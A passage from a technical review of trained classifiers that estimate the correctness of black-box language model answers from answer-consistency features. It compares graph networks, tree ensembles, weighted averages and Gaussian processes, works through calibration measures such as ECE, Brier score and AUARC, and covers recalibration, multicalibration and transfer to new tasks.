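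The features with the largest weights varied more by dataset than by language model. On CoQA, the top feature was word overlap among answers to the original prompt, and for three of the four models on Natural Questions it was word overlap among answers to the back-translated question. A word-overlap feature had the largest weight in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, but word overlap may not be more informative than meaning clusters. Overlap ranges from 0 to 1 and the number of clusters among five answers ranges from 1 to 5, so overlap needs a weight four times as large to have the same effect over its full range. Unless the features were first put on a common scale, comparing their weights favours overlap.

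The classifier for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD relied almost entirely on one feature, word overlap among answers to reordered passages. No other feature had a weight above 0.0001. A logistic regression on one feature ranks answers exactly as the feature does, so the classifier's AUROC of 0.80 is essentially the feature's own. The best untrained score, word overlap without reordering, had an AUROC of 0.70. The gain therefore came from reordering the passages in the prompt, and the labels served only to pick out the useful feature.

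### Graph networks

Li and colleagues treat the 30 answers to a question as the nodes of a graph, and weight the edge between every pair by their similarity. They also group the answers into at most three clusters. Each node starts with only its cluster number, not the answer's text. The number is written as a list, such as (1, 0, 0) for the largest cluster. A graph neural network then estimates a probability for each node.

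In each layer, a node collects the lists of all the nodes, weighted by similarity. In a standard graph convolutional network, the update is

*h*<sub>i</sub>′ = ReLU(Θ Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *h*<sub>j</sub> / √(*d*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub>)).

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list at node *i*, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between two answers, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the degree of answer *i*, Θ is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the French example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weighted sum is (0.82, 0.11, 0.11) for a Paris answer and (0.33, 0.45, 0.14) for Lyon. The sum for a Paris answer comes mostly from its own cluster, while much of the sum for Lyon comes from a rival cluster. The learned weights then convert these sums into new features for the next layer. After three layers, the network outputs a probability for each answer,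 and training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the labels of all 30 answers.

This design suits a user who wants a probability for one particular answer. The same weights can also process 10 or 50 answers, unlike a classifier that needs exactly 20 eigenvalues. Changing the number of answers could still make the estimates less accurate.

The next table gives the AUROC for the network, for an untrained graph score from Lin and colleagues, and for APRICOT, the language model fine-tuned to judge answers from their text.

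| Language model and dataset | Graph network | Untrained graph score | APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.842 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3, CoQA | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3, HotpotQA | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.754 | 0.696 | 0.742 |
| Vicuna, TruthfulQA | 0.774 | 0.647 | 0.769 |
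| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.782 |

The network beats the untrained score in all eight rows, by 0.006 to 0.127. Its lead over APRICOT, which also learns from labels, is at most 0.033 for Vicuna, and it is slightly behind APRICOT for Llama 3 on HotpotQA. These figures cover only the most likely answer to each question, so they do not show how well the network separates true from false answers to the same question. That ability is the main appeal of scoring every answer.

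The advantage also depends on having enough labels. On TriviaQA with Llama 3, the network ranked answers worse than the untrained score did when it had 100 or 300 training questions, and matched it at 500. This is unsurprising because the network's layer sizes imply about 660,000 parameters, compared with 12 in Pedapati and colleagues' logistic regression. Much of that capacity may be unnecessary, since results were stable with one to four layers.

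Li and colleagues give an example of how agreement between answers adds to what the text shows. Llama 3 named David Schofield as the actor who plays Jack Sparrow's father in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. Its other answers included Martin Klebba, Geoffrey Rush and, correctly, Keith Richards. The graph network gave the Schofield answer a 0.23 probability of being correct, and APRICOT gave it 0.79. When the researchers added the answers' sentence vectors to the graph network, AUROC on TriviaQA fell to 0.75 because the network overfitted the training questions. Pedapati and colleagues also found that adding the words of the prompt helped little or not at all.

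### Tree ensembles and similar questions

A decision tree sorts questions into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest eigenvalue exceeds 12. Its estimate is the share of true answers among the training questions in the same final group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training set. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. Trees can easily treat a 15–5 split as a special case if the training set contains enough examples of it.

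On a question unlike any in the training set, a tree ensemble keeps the estimate from the nearest group, logistic regression extends its trend towards 0 or 1, and a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean. This caution in unfamiliar cases is one reason to choose the Gaussian process.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) fits both a random forest and a logistic regression and keeps the one with the higher AUROC. The logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The consistency features are semantic entropy, a Laplacian score and kernel language entropy, all computed from 21 answers. The classifier also looks up the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set and uses how similar they are and whether the language model answered them correctly, so it can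 learn that a topic is difficult without receiving the text. Adding the question's vector did not consistently improve the results.

They tested the method on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano with four datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of the best of the three consistency scores. But two of the datasets were multiple choice, and on those the consistency scores did badly and the model's own stated probability of being right often did better. The method's average lead was 0.03 over the better of the stated probability and the best consistency score in each case. Results for Llama 4 Maverick were similar.

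The value of each signal depended on the task. Removing the consistency scores lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.67 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Similar questions added less, raising AUROC by an average of about 0.015 when combined with the model's stated probability.

In the study, the best classifier depended on the task. The main results give figures only for the best one, so they do not show how much the random forest and the logistic regression differed in performance.

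### Weighted averages

A weighted average is simpler still. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, present a software toolkit called UQLM that puts several scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub>.

The score is a weighted average of components that include agreement between answers, token probabilities where available, and verdicts from language models used as judges. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. A search program picks the weights that give the highest AUROC on a set of labelled answers. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability that the answer is true, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

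On the tuning data, the average ranks answers at least as well as its best component, because it could put all the weight on that component, but this isn't guaranteed on new data. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the average on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, and it came first or second in AUROC on four of them. They also report the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the average beat the best consistency score on one benchmark, tied on two and lost on three. The differences were small, and the best single score changed from one benchmark to another, so the main benefit of the average is that users don't have to guess which score will work.

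Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of the individual scores outperformed it. This conflicts with Pedapati and colleagues' results, and Bouchard and Chauhan give no figures or details that would explain the difference. With about 800 labelled answers and a handful of features, a suitable penalty on the weights should normally prevent such a poor result.

Logistic regression did far better than a plain average in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026), which asked nine models ten questions about each item in three yes-or-no tasks. The questions were either paraphrases of the task or narrower sub-questions. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, averaging the replies to the sub-questions gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.46, below the roughly 0.65 expected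 from random scores. Logistic regression on the same replies gave 0.91. A high score pointed to "yes" for some sub-questions and "no" for others, so averaging cancelled the signal, while logistic regression could give each sub-question a positive or negative weight.

Consistency features rarely have this problem, because more agreement usually means an answer is more likely to be true, however agreement is measured. Training should therefore improve their ranking less. Even in Sun and colleagues' study, logistic regression on ten paraphrases ranked items better than the model's single stated confidence in only 9 of 25 combinations of model and dataset. It helped weaker models most. The regression predicted each item's correct class rather than whether the model's answer was true, so these figures apply only loosely here.

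### How much the choice of classifier matters

Most studies compare a trained classifier with scores computed without labels. Using labels to fit a rising curve from a single score to a probability would not change the score's AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. When Li and colleagues fitted such curves to the untrained graph score, its AUROC stayed at 0.842. But labels can improve a ranking by choosing or combining several scores, so a fair test of an elaborate classifier needs a simple one trained on the same features and labels.

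Comparisons with other trained methods are rarer, and those methods usually use different features. Hoche and colleagues include two classifiers trained on the language model's hidden states in another version of their experiments, which takes its test labels from a larger judge model. The Gaussian process had an average AUROC of 0.788, against 0.761 and 0.711 for these classifiers. Kernel language entropy, which uses no labels, scored 0.765, higher than both classifiers, so training alone does not guarantee an advantage.

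Yaldiz and colleagues found the same when they tested two trained methods, LARS and SAPLMA, on Llama 3. LARS uses token probabilities, and SAPLMA uses hidden states. On TriviaQA, LARS had an AUROC of 0.86 and SAPLMA 0.85, compared with 0.81 for eccentricity, an untrained consistency score. On claims from long biographies, eccentricity did better, with 0.70 compared with 0.68 for LARS and 0.65 for SAPLMA.

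Comparisons can also understate how well trained methods perform. APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 in Li and colleagues' experiments, but between 0.41 and 0.54 in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, which ran APRICOT with its default settings. The language models and most of the datasets differed, but scores no better than chance are more likely to mean that APRICOT needed tuning than to reflect its best performance.

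| Study | Main method | Trained rival | Same features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoche and colleagues | Gaussian process | classifiers on hidden states | no |
| Pedapati and colleagues | logistic regression | none | – |
| Li and colleagues | graph network | APRICOT | no |
| *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* | better of logistic regression and random forest | APRICOT | no |
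| Bouchard and Chauhan | weighted average | logistic regression | yes, but no figures |

No published study appears to compare a Gaussian process, logistic regression and tree ensembles on identical consistency features. The nearest evidence comes from other features. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) compares classifiers that use a model's written reasoning to predict whether it labelled classroom dialogue correctly. A random forest had an F1 score of 0.83, gradient boosting 0.81 and logistic regression 0.80. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) combines five signals with logistic regression, but uses a single signal instead whenever that signal ranks the validation answers better, which happened at least once.

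The missing test would be cheap, since it needs no new answers from a language model. A researcher could take the 20 eigenvalues and the labels that Hoche and colleagues already have, and fit each of these to the same training questions:

- logistic regression on the largest eigenvalue alone
- logistic regression on all 20 eigenvalues, with and without their entropy
- a random forest and gradient boosting
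- a Gaussian process, with its prior mean set to zero and to the base rate.

Each method should get the same amount of tuning, using only the training questions. Training sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 5,000 questions would show whether the Gaussian process has an advantage when labels are scarce. The Brier score would show differences in the predicted probabilities that AUROC misses. The test set must be large because the differences between methods may be small. With equal numbers of true and false answers and an AUROC of about 0.80, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 1,600 questions, even if the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9.

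Existing results suggest that the gap between logistic regression and the Gaussian process would be modest. Hoche and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC with fourteen kernel settings, and changing the number of layers in Li and colleagues' network made little difference. If logistic regression matched the Gaussian process at every training size, the remaining reason to prefer the Gaussian process would be its standard deviation, which grows when a question is unlike the training data.

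## Checking and correcting calibration

A classifier that ranks answers well can still produce inaccurate probabilities, so researchers have to check the probabilities separately. The easiest test to pass uses new questions from the training task, answered by the same language model. If the probabilities are inaccurate there, they are unlikely to be accurate elsewhere. Researchers must not use the test questions to train the classifier, choose its settings or correct its probabilities.

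### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram sorts the test answers into bins by stated probability. It then plots the share of true answers in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. Under perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The table gives the numbers for such a diagram, using an invented test of 1,000 questions with one answer each. The 95% interval for a share *s* of *n* answers is *s* ± 1.96√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

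| Stated probability | Answers | Average stated | Share true | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 150 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10–0.22 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28–0.44 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.55 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 250 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 250 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 |

In the first three bins, the gap between the stated and observed figures could be due to chance. In the last two, the classifier is overconfident, since the stated figures of 0.71 and 0.90 lie above the intervals. The ECE of 0.07 gives the average size of the error, but not its direction or which bins it occurs in.

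The number of answers per bin also matters, because a classifier that puts every answer in one bin can lie on the diagonal without separating true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of answers in each bar of their diagrams. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, their graph network spread the answers over many bins, and the bars stayed close to the diagonal.

### How bins and sample size affect the ECE

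Even perfectly calibrated probabilities have a positive ECE on a finite test set. The share of true answers in each bin differs slightly by chance from its expected value, and the ECE takes absolute values, so these differences add up instead of cancelling. If *N* answers have stated probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are grouped into *B* bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 0.31√(*B*/*N*).

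| Test answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With ten bins, an ECE of 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration on 500 questions but strong evidence on 5,000. Using fewer bins reduces noise in the estimate but can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin cancel out. Two ECEs are comparable only if they were computed with similar numbers of bins and answers.

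A simulation can estimate how large the ECE would be by chance if the stated probabilities were correct. The researcher keeps those probabilities, uses them to draw new true-or-false labels at random, and recomputes the ECE, repeating the draw perhaps 1,000 times. For the invented test, this would give an ECE of about 0.02 on average and rarely more than 0.04, so the observed 0.07 reflects real miscalibration.

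Bootstrap intervals are the usual way to express uncertainty about a measure. A program draws questions from the test set at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, computes the measure, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program must draw each question together with all 30 of its answers, because those answers are not independent. The method suits AUROC and the Brier score, but it tends to overstate the ECE because resampling adds more noise.

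The ± figures in papers often leave out the chance error from the choice of test questions. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different training and validation splits but, as they describe it, the same test set. Their standard deviations therefore show only how much the results vary with the training and validation data.

### Why the ECE of a raw score means little

Entropy is not a probability, so computing its ECE requires converting it to a number between 0 and 1, and there are many ways to do that. Suppose ten sampled answers split 7–2–1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.80. Dividing by the largest possible value, ln 10, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.65. Using the largest entropy in the test set instead of ln 10, say 1.2, gives 0.33. The formula e<sup>−entropy</sup> gives 0.45. All three methods rank the questions in the same order,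 so AUROC doesn't change, but the ECE can vary widely.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. One method scored each answer by its semantic entropy over five samples, divided by ln 5. This score was expected to be lower for correct answers than for false ones, but it was slightly higher, so Cherif replaced each score *s* with 1 − *s*. The reversed score had an ECE of 0.083, the lowest of the six. Cherif says the reversal doesn't affect calibration, but it does, because it changes a score of 0.2 to 0.8. Cherif also chose the direction after seeing the results, which uses the test labels.

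The same caution applies whenever a trained classifier has a lower ECE than an untrained score. A fair comparison would first recalibrate the untrained score on the labels used to train the classifier.

### How well calibrated the classifiers are

Pedapati and colleagues' logistic regression had an ECE of 0.01 to 0.06 across 16 combinations of question-answering dataset and model, averaging 0.03. Its ECE for GPT-4 was never above 0.02. The best untrained score for each combination had an average ECE of 0.075. Even with 250 training examples instead of 1,000, the regression's ECE stayed between 0.02 and 0.07 for all 16 combinations.

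Logistic regression fitted without a penalty on its constant term gives the training answers probabilities that add up to the number of true answers among them. The average probability therefore equals the fraction of training answers that are true, and it should stay close to the true fraction on new questions from the same task.

That makes the results on summaries surprising. The ECE was 0.07 and 0.09 for Pegasus, but 0.19 and 0.20 for BART. The classifier barely separated BART's good summaries from its bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.57, so its probabilities should have stayed close to the base rate and the ECE should have been small. Pedapati and colleagues do not explain the error. A common cause of such errors is giving extra weight to the rarer label during fitting, which pulls the average probability towards 0.5.

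Li and colleagues' graph network had an expected calibration error of 0.013 to 0.037 on four datasets with Llama 3, and 0.022 to 0.059 with Vicuna. Its Brier scores with Llama 3 were 0.124 to 0.151.

The Gaussian process results vary far more. The next table compares the ECE of Hoche and colleagues' classifier with the lowest ECE among the eight baselines. Values for the six image datasets are averages over four models.

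| Dataset | Gaussian process | Lowest baseline | Name of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.036 | 0.066 | Kernel language entropy |
| OKVQA | 0.072 | 0.075 | Kernel language entropy |
| TriviaQA | 0.139 | 0.078 | Kernel language entropy |
| ADVQA | 0.173 | 0.105 | Kernel language entropy |
| Imagenette | 0.199 | 0.094 | Cov Eigenscore |
| VQARAD | 0.210 | 0.132 | Predictive entropy |
| VizWiz | 0.356 | 0.112 | Predictive entropy |
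| PopQA | 0.420 | 0.050 | UMPIRE |

According to the paper's abstract, the method consistently achieves "state-of-the-art calibration", but it has the lowest ECE on only two of the eight datasets. On VizWiz, its ECE is higher than that of every baseline. On PopQA, the classifier has its best AUROC, 0.908, and its worst ECE, 0.420, so it ranks answers very well but its probabilities are wrong by 42 percentage points on average. The baselines are raw scores whose ECEs depend on a rescaling that the paper does not describe, so their lower ECEs do not prove that they are better calibrated. The classifier's calibration errors are a problem regardless of that rescaling.

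Calibration also depended on the language model. On CIFAR10, OKVQA, VQARAD and ADVQA, the two Qwen models were well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.007 and 0.060. The ECE of the other two models on the same datasets ranged from 0.013 to 0.442. Seven of the eight Qwen results appear to have been rounded to two decimals, while the others have three, so they may come from a separate run.

### Looking for the cause of the VizWiz error

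Hoche and colleagues' experiments rule out several explanations for the high ECE on VizWiz with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It stayed between 0.295 and 0.330 across 14 kernel settings, and changing the encoder or the number of training questions made just as little difference. A mismatch between training and test questions is also an unlikely explanation, because both sets came from the original VizWiz training set. OKVQA's training and test questions came from different parts of OKVQA, yet its ECE was much lower.

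A prior mean of zero, which pulls a Gaussian process's estimates towards 0.5, cannot explain so large an error either. A classifier that always output 0.5 would have an ECE equal to the distance between 0.5 and the base rate. To reach the 0.473 found for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the base rate would have to be below 0.03 or above 0.97, and it was between these values. A classifier that learned only the training set's base rate and always output it would have an ECE of about 0.01 on the 2,000 test questions.

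The ECE may therefore have been calculated incorrectly. Hoche and colleagues define it by comparing a prediction's "confidence" with the fraction that is correct, which could be misread. If the classifier gives an answer a 0.1 probability of being true, its confidence in the verdict "false" is 0.9. A program might mistakenly compare that 0.9 with the share of such answers that are true. For a perfectly calibrated classifier that share is about 0.1, so the program would record a gap of 0.8 when there is almost none. This mistake would raise the ECE most on tasks with many false answers and would not change the AUROC. However, it is hard to reconcile with the low ECEs on CIFAR10, and only the code could show whether it happened.

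### A ceiling on AUARC

The paper's AUARC figures, which measure how accuracy improves as the least certain answers are dropped, also suggest a problem. On VizWiz, the Gaussian process beats the best baseline by 0.03 in AUROC but by 0.16 in AUARC (0.818 against 0.657).

AUARC has a ceiling that depends only on the base rate *a*. With a perfect ranking, every true answer comes before every false one. If the user keeps a fraction *t* of the answers, accuracy is 1 as long as *t* is at most *a*, and *a*/*t* after that. The area under this curve is

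*a* + ∫<sub>*a*</sub><sup>1</sup> (*a*/*t*) d*t* = *a*(1 − ln *a*).

The ceiling is 0.66 for a base rate of 0.3 and 0.85 for a base rate of 0.5. Hoche and colleagues do not report the base rates alongside these results, but a baseline's AUROC and AUARC together limit what the base rate can be. Let *U* be the position of a true answer in the ranking, as a fraction of the list counted from the top. AUARC equals *a* times the average of −ln *U*, and that average is at least −ln of the average *U*. On average, a true answer has half of the true answers and a share 1 − AUROC of the false answers above it. Therefore

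AUARC ≥ −*a* ln[*a*/2 + (1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC)].

On PopQA, UMPIRE has an AUROC of 0.871 and an AUARC of 0.570. Both scores are possible only if at most 49% of the answers are correct, in which case even a perfect ranking would have an AUARC of at most 0.84. The Gaussian process has a reported AUARC of 0.902, well above this ceiling, and Cos Eigenscore is slightly above it at 0.846. On VizWiz with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.80, but the Gaussian process has a reported AUARC of 0.872.

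The methods therefore cannot all have been scored in the same way on the same answers. One possible explanation is that the Gaussian process's AUARC measures how often its own true-or-false verdicts are right, rather than how often the language model's answers are true. Rejecting a false answer would then count as a success and raise the figure. AUARC jumps similarly in Pedapati and colleagues' results for Llama 2 on SQuAD, from at most 0.37 for the untrained scores to 0.68, while AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.83. AUROC is safer for comparing methods in both papers.

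### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the features or the classifier. It needs labelled questions that the classifier did not train on, and the final test needs another set used for neither training nor recalibration.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with the score *z* as its only feature:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*Az* + *B*)</sup>).

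If the score is already a probability *q*, a natural choice for *z* is its log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With this choice, fitting to the bin averages of the invented test gives *A* = 0.67 and *B* = −0.13. A stated probability of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, so the corrected log-odds are 0.67 × 2.20 − 0.13 = 1.34, and the corrected probability is 0.79. The other bin averages change as follows.

| Average stated | After Platt scaling | Share true |
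|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.01, though this is measured on the same data used to fit *A* and *B*. A value of *A* below 1 pulls the probabilities away from the extremes, which is the usual correction for overconfidence. Because the method fits only two numbers, a few hundred labels are often enough, but it fails if the true relation does not follow this S-shaped curve.

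**Histogram binning** replaces every probability in a bin with the share of true answers there, so all answers in the top bin of the invented test would get 0.78. It requires no assumption about the shape of the relation, but the corrected values jump at bin edges and all answers within a bin are tied.

**Isotonic regression** chooses its own bins. It finds the rising step function that fits the labels with the smallest squared error. Take ten answers in order of increasing stated probability, with these labels (1 for true):

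0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the method merges the two and gives both their average, and it keeps merging until nothing falls. The third and fourth answers merge to 0.5. The eighth answer merges with the three before it to give 0.75. The result is

0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1.

Isotonic regression now gives the last two answers a probability of 1 based on two labels, which shows how easily it overfits a small set. It usually needs a thousand labels or more.

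Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order whenever *A* is positive. The Gaussian process already ranks answers well on PopQA, so Platt scaling would be an obvious thing to try on its estimates there, but Hoche and colleagues report no recalibration.

### Recalibrating an untrained score

Li and colleagues applied isotonic regression and Platt scaling to Lin and colleagues' untrained graph score. The table compares the expected calibration errors (ECEs) of the recalibrated scores with that of Li and colleagues' own network.

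| Model and dataset | Raw score | Isotonic | Platt | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3, CoQA | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 0.239 | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3, HotpotQA | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.023 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.202 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
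| Vicuna, TruthfulQA | 0.226 | 0.092 | 0.183 | 0.059 |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 0.202 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.022 |

On TriviaQA with Llama 3, Platt scaling closed about two thirds of the ECE gap between the raw score and the network. The network ranked those answers only slightly better, so a user with few labels would lose little by choosing Platt scaling on this dataset. However, the network had the lowest ECE in every row, by a large margin on HotpotQA and TruthfulQA.

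Isotonic regression lowered the ECE in all eight cases and Platt scaling in seven. On HotpotQA with Llama 3, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.177 but improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.160. This is possible because the Brier score squares the errors, so it can fall when a few very large errors shrink, even if many small ones grow. Still, a curve fitted to labels from the same dataset should not be wrong by 18 points on average, and Li and colleagues do not explain why it was.

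Comparing the ECE with the Brier score reveals other doubtful figures in these experiments. After recalibration, the graph score for Vicuna on TruthfulQA had a Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from always stating a confidence of 0.5. Another baseline, which asked Vicuna to put its confidence into words, had an ECE of 0.009 on CoQA, the lowest of any method, but an AUROC of 0.495 and a Brier score of 0.455. With ten equal bins, the Brier score could be at most about 0.31 at that ECE, so either the ECE or the Brier score must be wrong, unless the bins were different. The network's ECEs and Brier scores do not conflict in this way, but its lead over the baselines may be less certain than it appears in the table.

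### Calibration within groups of questions

A classifier's probabilities can be right on average but wrong for every kind of question. Suppose a classifier gives 0.60 to all answers with a certain pattern of agreement, and half of those answers are about geography and half about medicine. If 80% of the geography answers and 40% of the medical ones are true, the classifier is calibrated overall, but its probability is 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for medicine. Classifiers that use consistency features can have this problem because the features don't include the question's topic.

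Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each of several groups, which may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error in a group by sorting its answers by stated probability and averaging the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. They correct the errors with a repeated form of histogram binning:

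1. For every combination of group and stated probability, compute the gap between that probability and the share of true answers.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, multiplied by its share of all answers.
3. Replace the stated probability there with the observed share.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen limit, which is looser for small groups.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly the quantity computed in step 2. The program has to repeat the search because groups overlap, so correcting the medical questions may also change the probabilities for legal ones.

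The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. A second language model read the reasoning and assigned the answers to these groups.

Grouping answers by topic alone left large errors. Among computer-security answers with a stated probability between 0.70 and 0.80, 74.7% were true, close to the average stated probability of 0.761. But only 50.0% were true where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of only about 34 and 53 answers, but a 41-point difference is much too large to be chance. Using each group's observed share of true answers as its probability would reduce the average squared error on these answers by about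 0.04.

The next table gives Brier scores on held-out questions.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both kinds | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. But ordinary histogram binning alone achieved 65% to 86% of the total improvement, so it makes sense to try it first. Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics on all four datasets, without using the topics. The errors followed the same pattern across topics. In six MMLU topics, when the initial score was above 0.90, histogram binning gave too high a probability to answers whose reasoning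 expressed uncertainty and too low a one to the others.

Fedorova and colleagues did not test a consistency-based classifier, but their method accepts any initial score, including one based on sampled answers. Grouping answers by their reasoning requires access to the model's written reasoning, which a black-box user may not have, but anyone can group them by topic, answer length or question type. The main drawback is that the program needs enough labelled answers in every combination of group and probability bin. Ten topics with ten probability bins each and 50 labels per combination would take 5,000 labelled answers, many more than the few hundred that are enough to train the classifier to rank answers.

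## Using the classifier on a new task or a new language model

Labelling answers takes the most work in building a classifier, so reusing a classifier on a new task or language model, which researchers call transfer, would save a lot of effort. A transferred classifier often still ranks answers well, but its probabilities can be badly wrong. Hoche and colleagues trained a classifier on llava-mistral-7b's answers to the medical-scan questions of VQARAD and tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. It ranked them practically as well as a classifier trained on Qwen's own answers (AUROC 0.729 versus 0.730), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (ECE 0.486 versus 0.060).

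### Why the ranking can survive when the probabilities do not

AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the answers. If answers with more agreement are more likely to be true on both tasks, a ranking learned on one will be roughly right on the other. The probabilities also depend on the base rate of true answers, which can differ greatly between tasks.

Suppose a classifier sorts answers into two groups by whether at least eight of ten sampled answers agree. On both tasks, 60% of true answers and 35% of false ones fall in the high-agreement group. The base rate of true answers is 0.7 on the old task and 0.4 on the new one. For 1,000 answers on each task, this gives the following counts.

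| Agreement | Old task: true, false | Share true | New task: true, false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 420, 105 | 0.80 | 240, 210 | 0.53 |
| Fewer than 8 | 280, 195 | 0.59 | 160, 390 | 0.29 |

The AUROC is 0.625 on both the old task and the new task. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the old task outputs probabilities of 0.80 and 0.59, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 on the old task to 0.28 on the new task.

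### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that an answer is true, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal the odds for the task as a whole multiplied by a factor that measures the evidence from agreement. In the example, that factor is 0.60/0.35 for the high-agreement group on both tasks. Only the odds for the whole task change, so

new odds = old odds × [*a*<sub>new</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>new</sub>)] / [*a*<sub>old</sub>/(1 − *a*<sub>old</sub>)],

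where *a*<sub>old</sub> and *a*<sub>new</sub> are the two base rates. An estimate of 0.80 has odds of 4. Multiplying by (0.4/0.6)/(0.7/0.3), which is 2/7, gives 8/7, or a probability of 0.53. The same step turns 0.59 into 0.29, and the ECE is zero again. The correction subtracts 1.25 from the log-odds of every answer, so it leaves the order alone.

The correction assumes that true answers show the same patterns of agreement on both tasks, and that false answers do too. Statisticians call this assumption label shift. It fails if, for example, the new task contains many popular misconceptions that the model repeats. If 60% of false answers now fall in the high-agreement group, the same share as for true ones, agreement no longer helps distinguish true answers from false ones. In each group, 40% of the answers are true, but the correction still gives 0.53 for the high-agreement group and 0.29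 for the other. Longer answers, a different labelling rule or a different sampling temperature can also break the assumption.

The safest way to estimate the new base rate is to use a small labelled sample. With 100 labels, the standard error of the base rate is about 0.05. A base rate between 0.35 and 0.45 lowers the estimate of 0.80 to between 0.48 and 0.58.

Inferring the base rate from how often the samples agree requires no labels, but the result can be wrong if the change is not a label shift. In the table, 45% of the new answers have high agreement, which under label shift is possible only if 40% are true. In the example with misconceptions, 60% of the answers have high agreement, and the same calculation wrongly gives a base rate of 100%.

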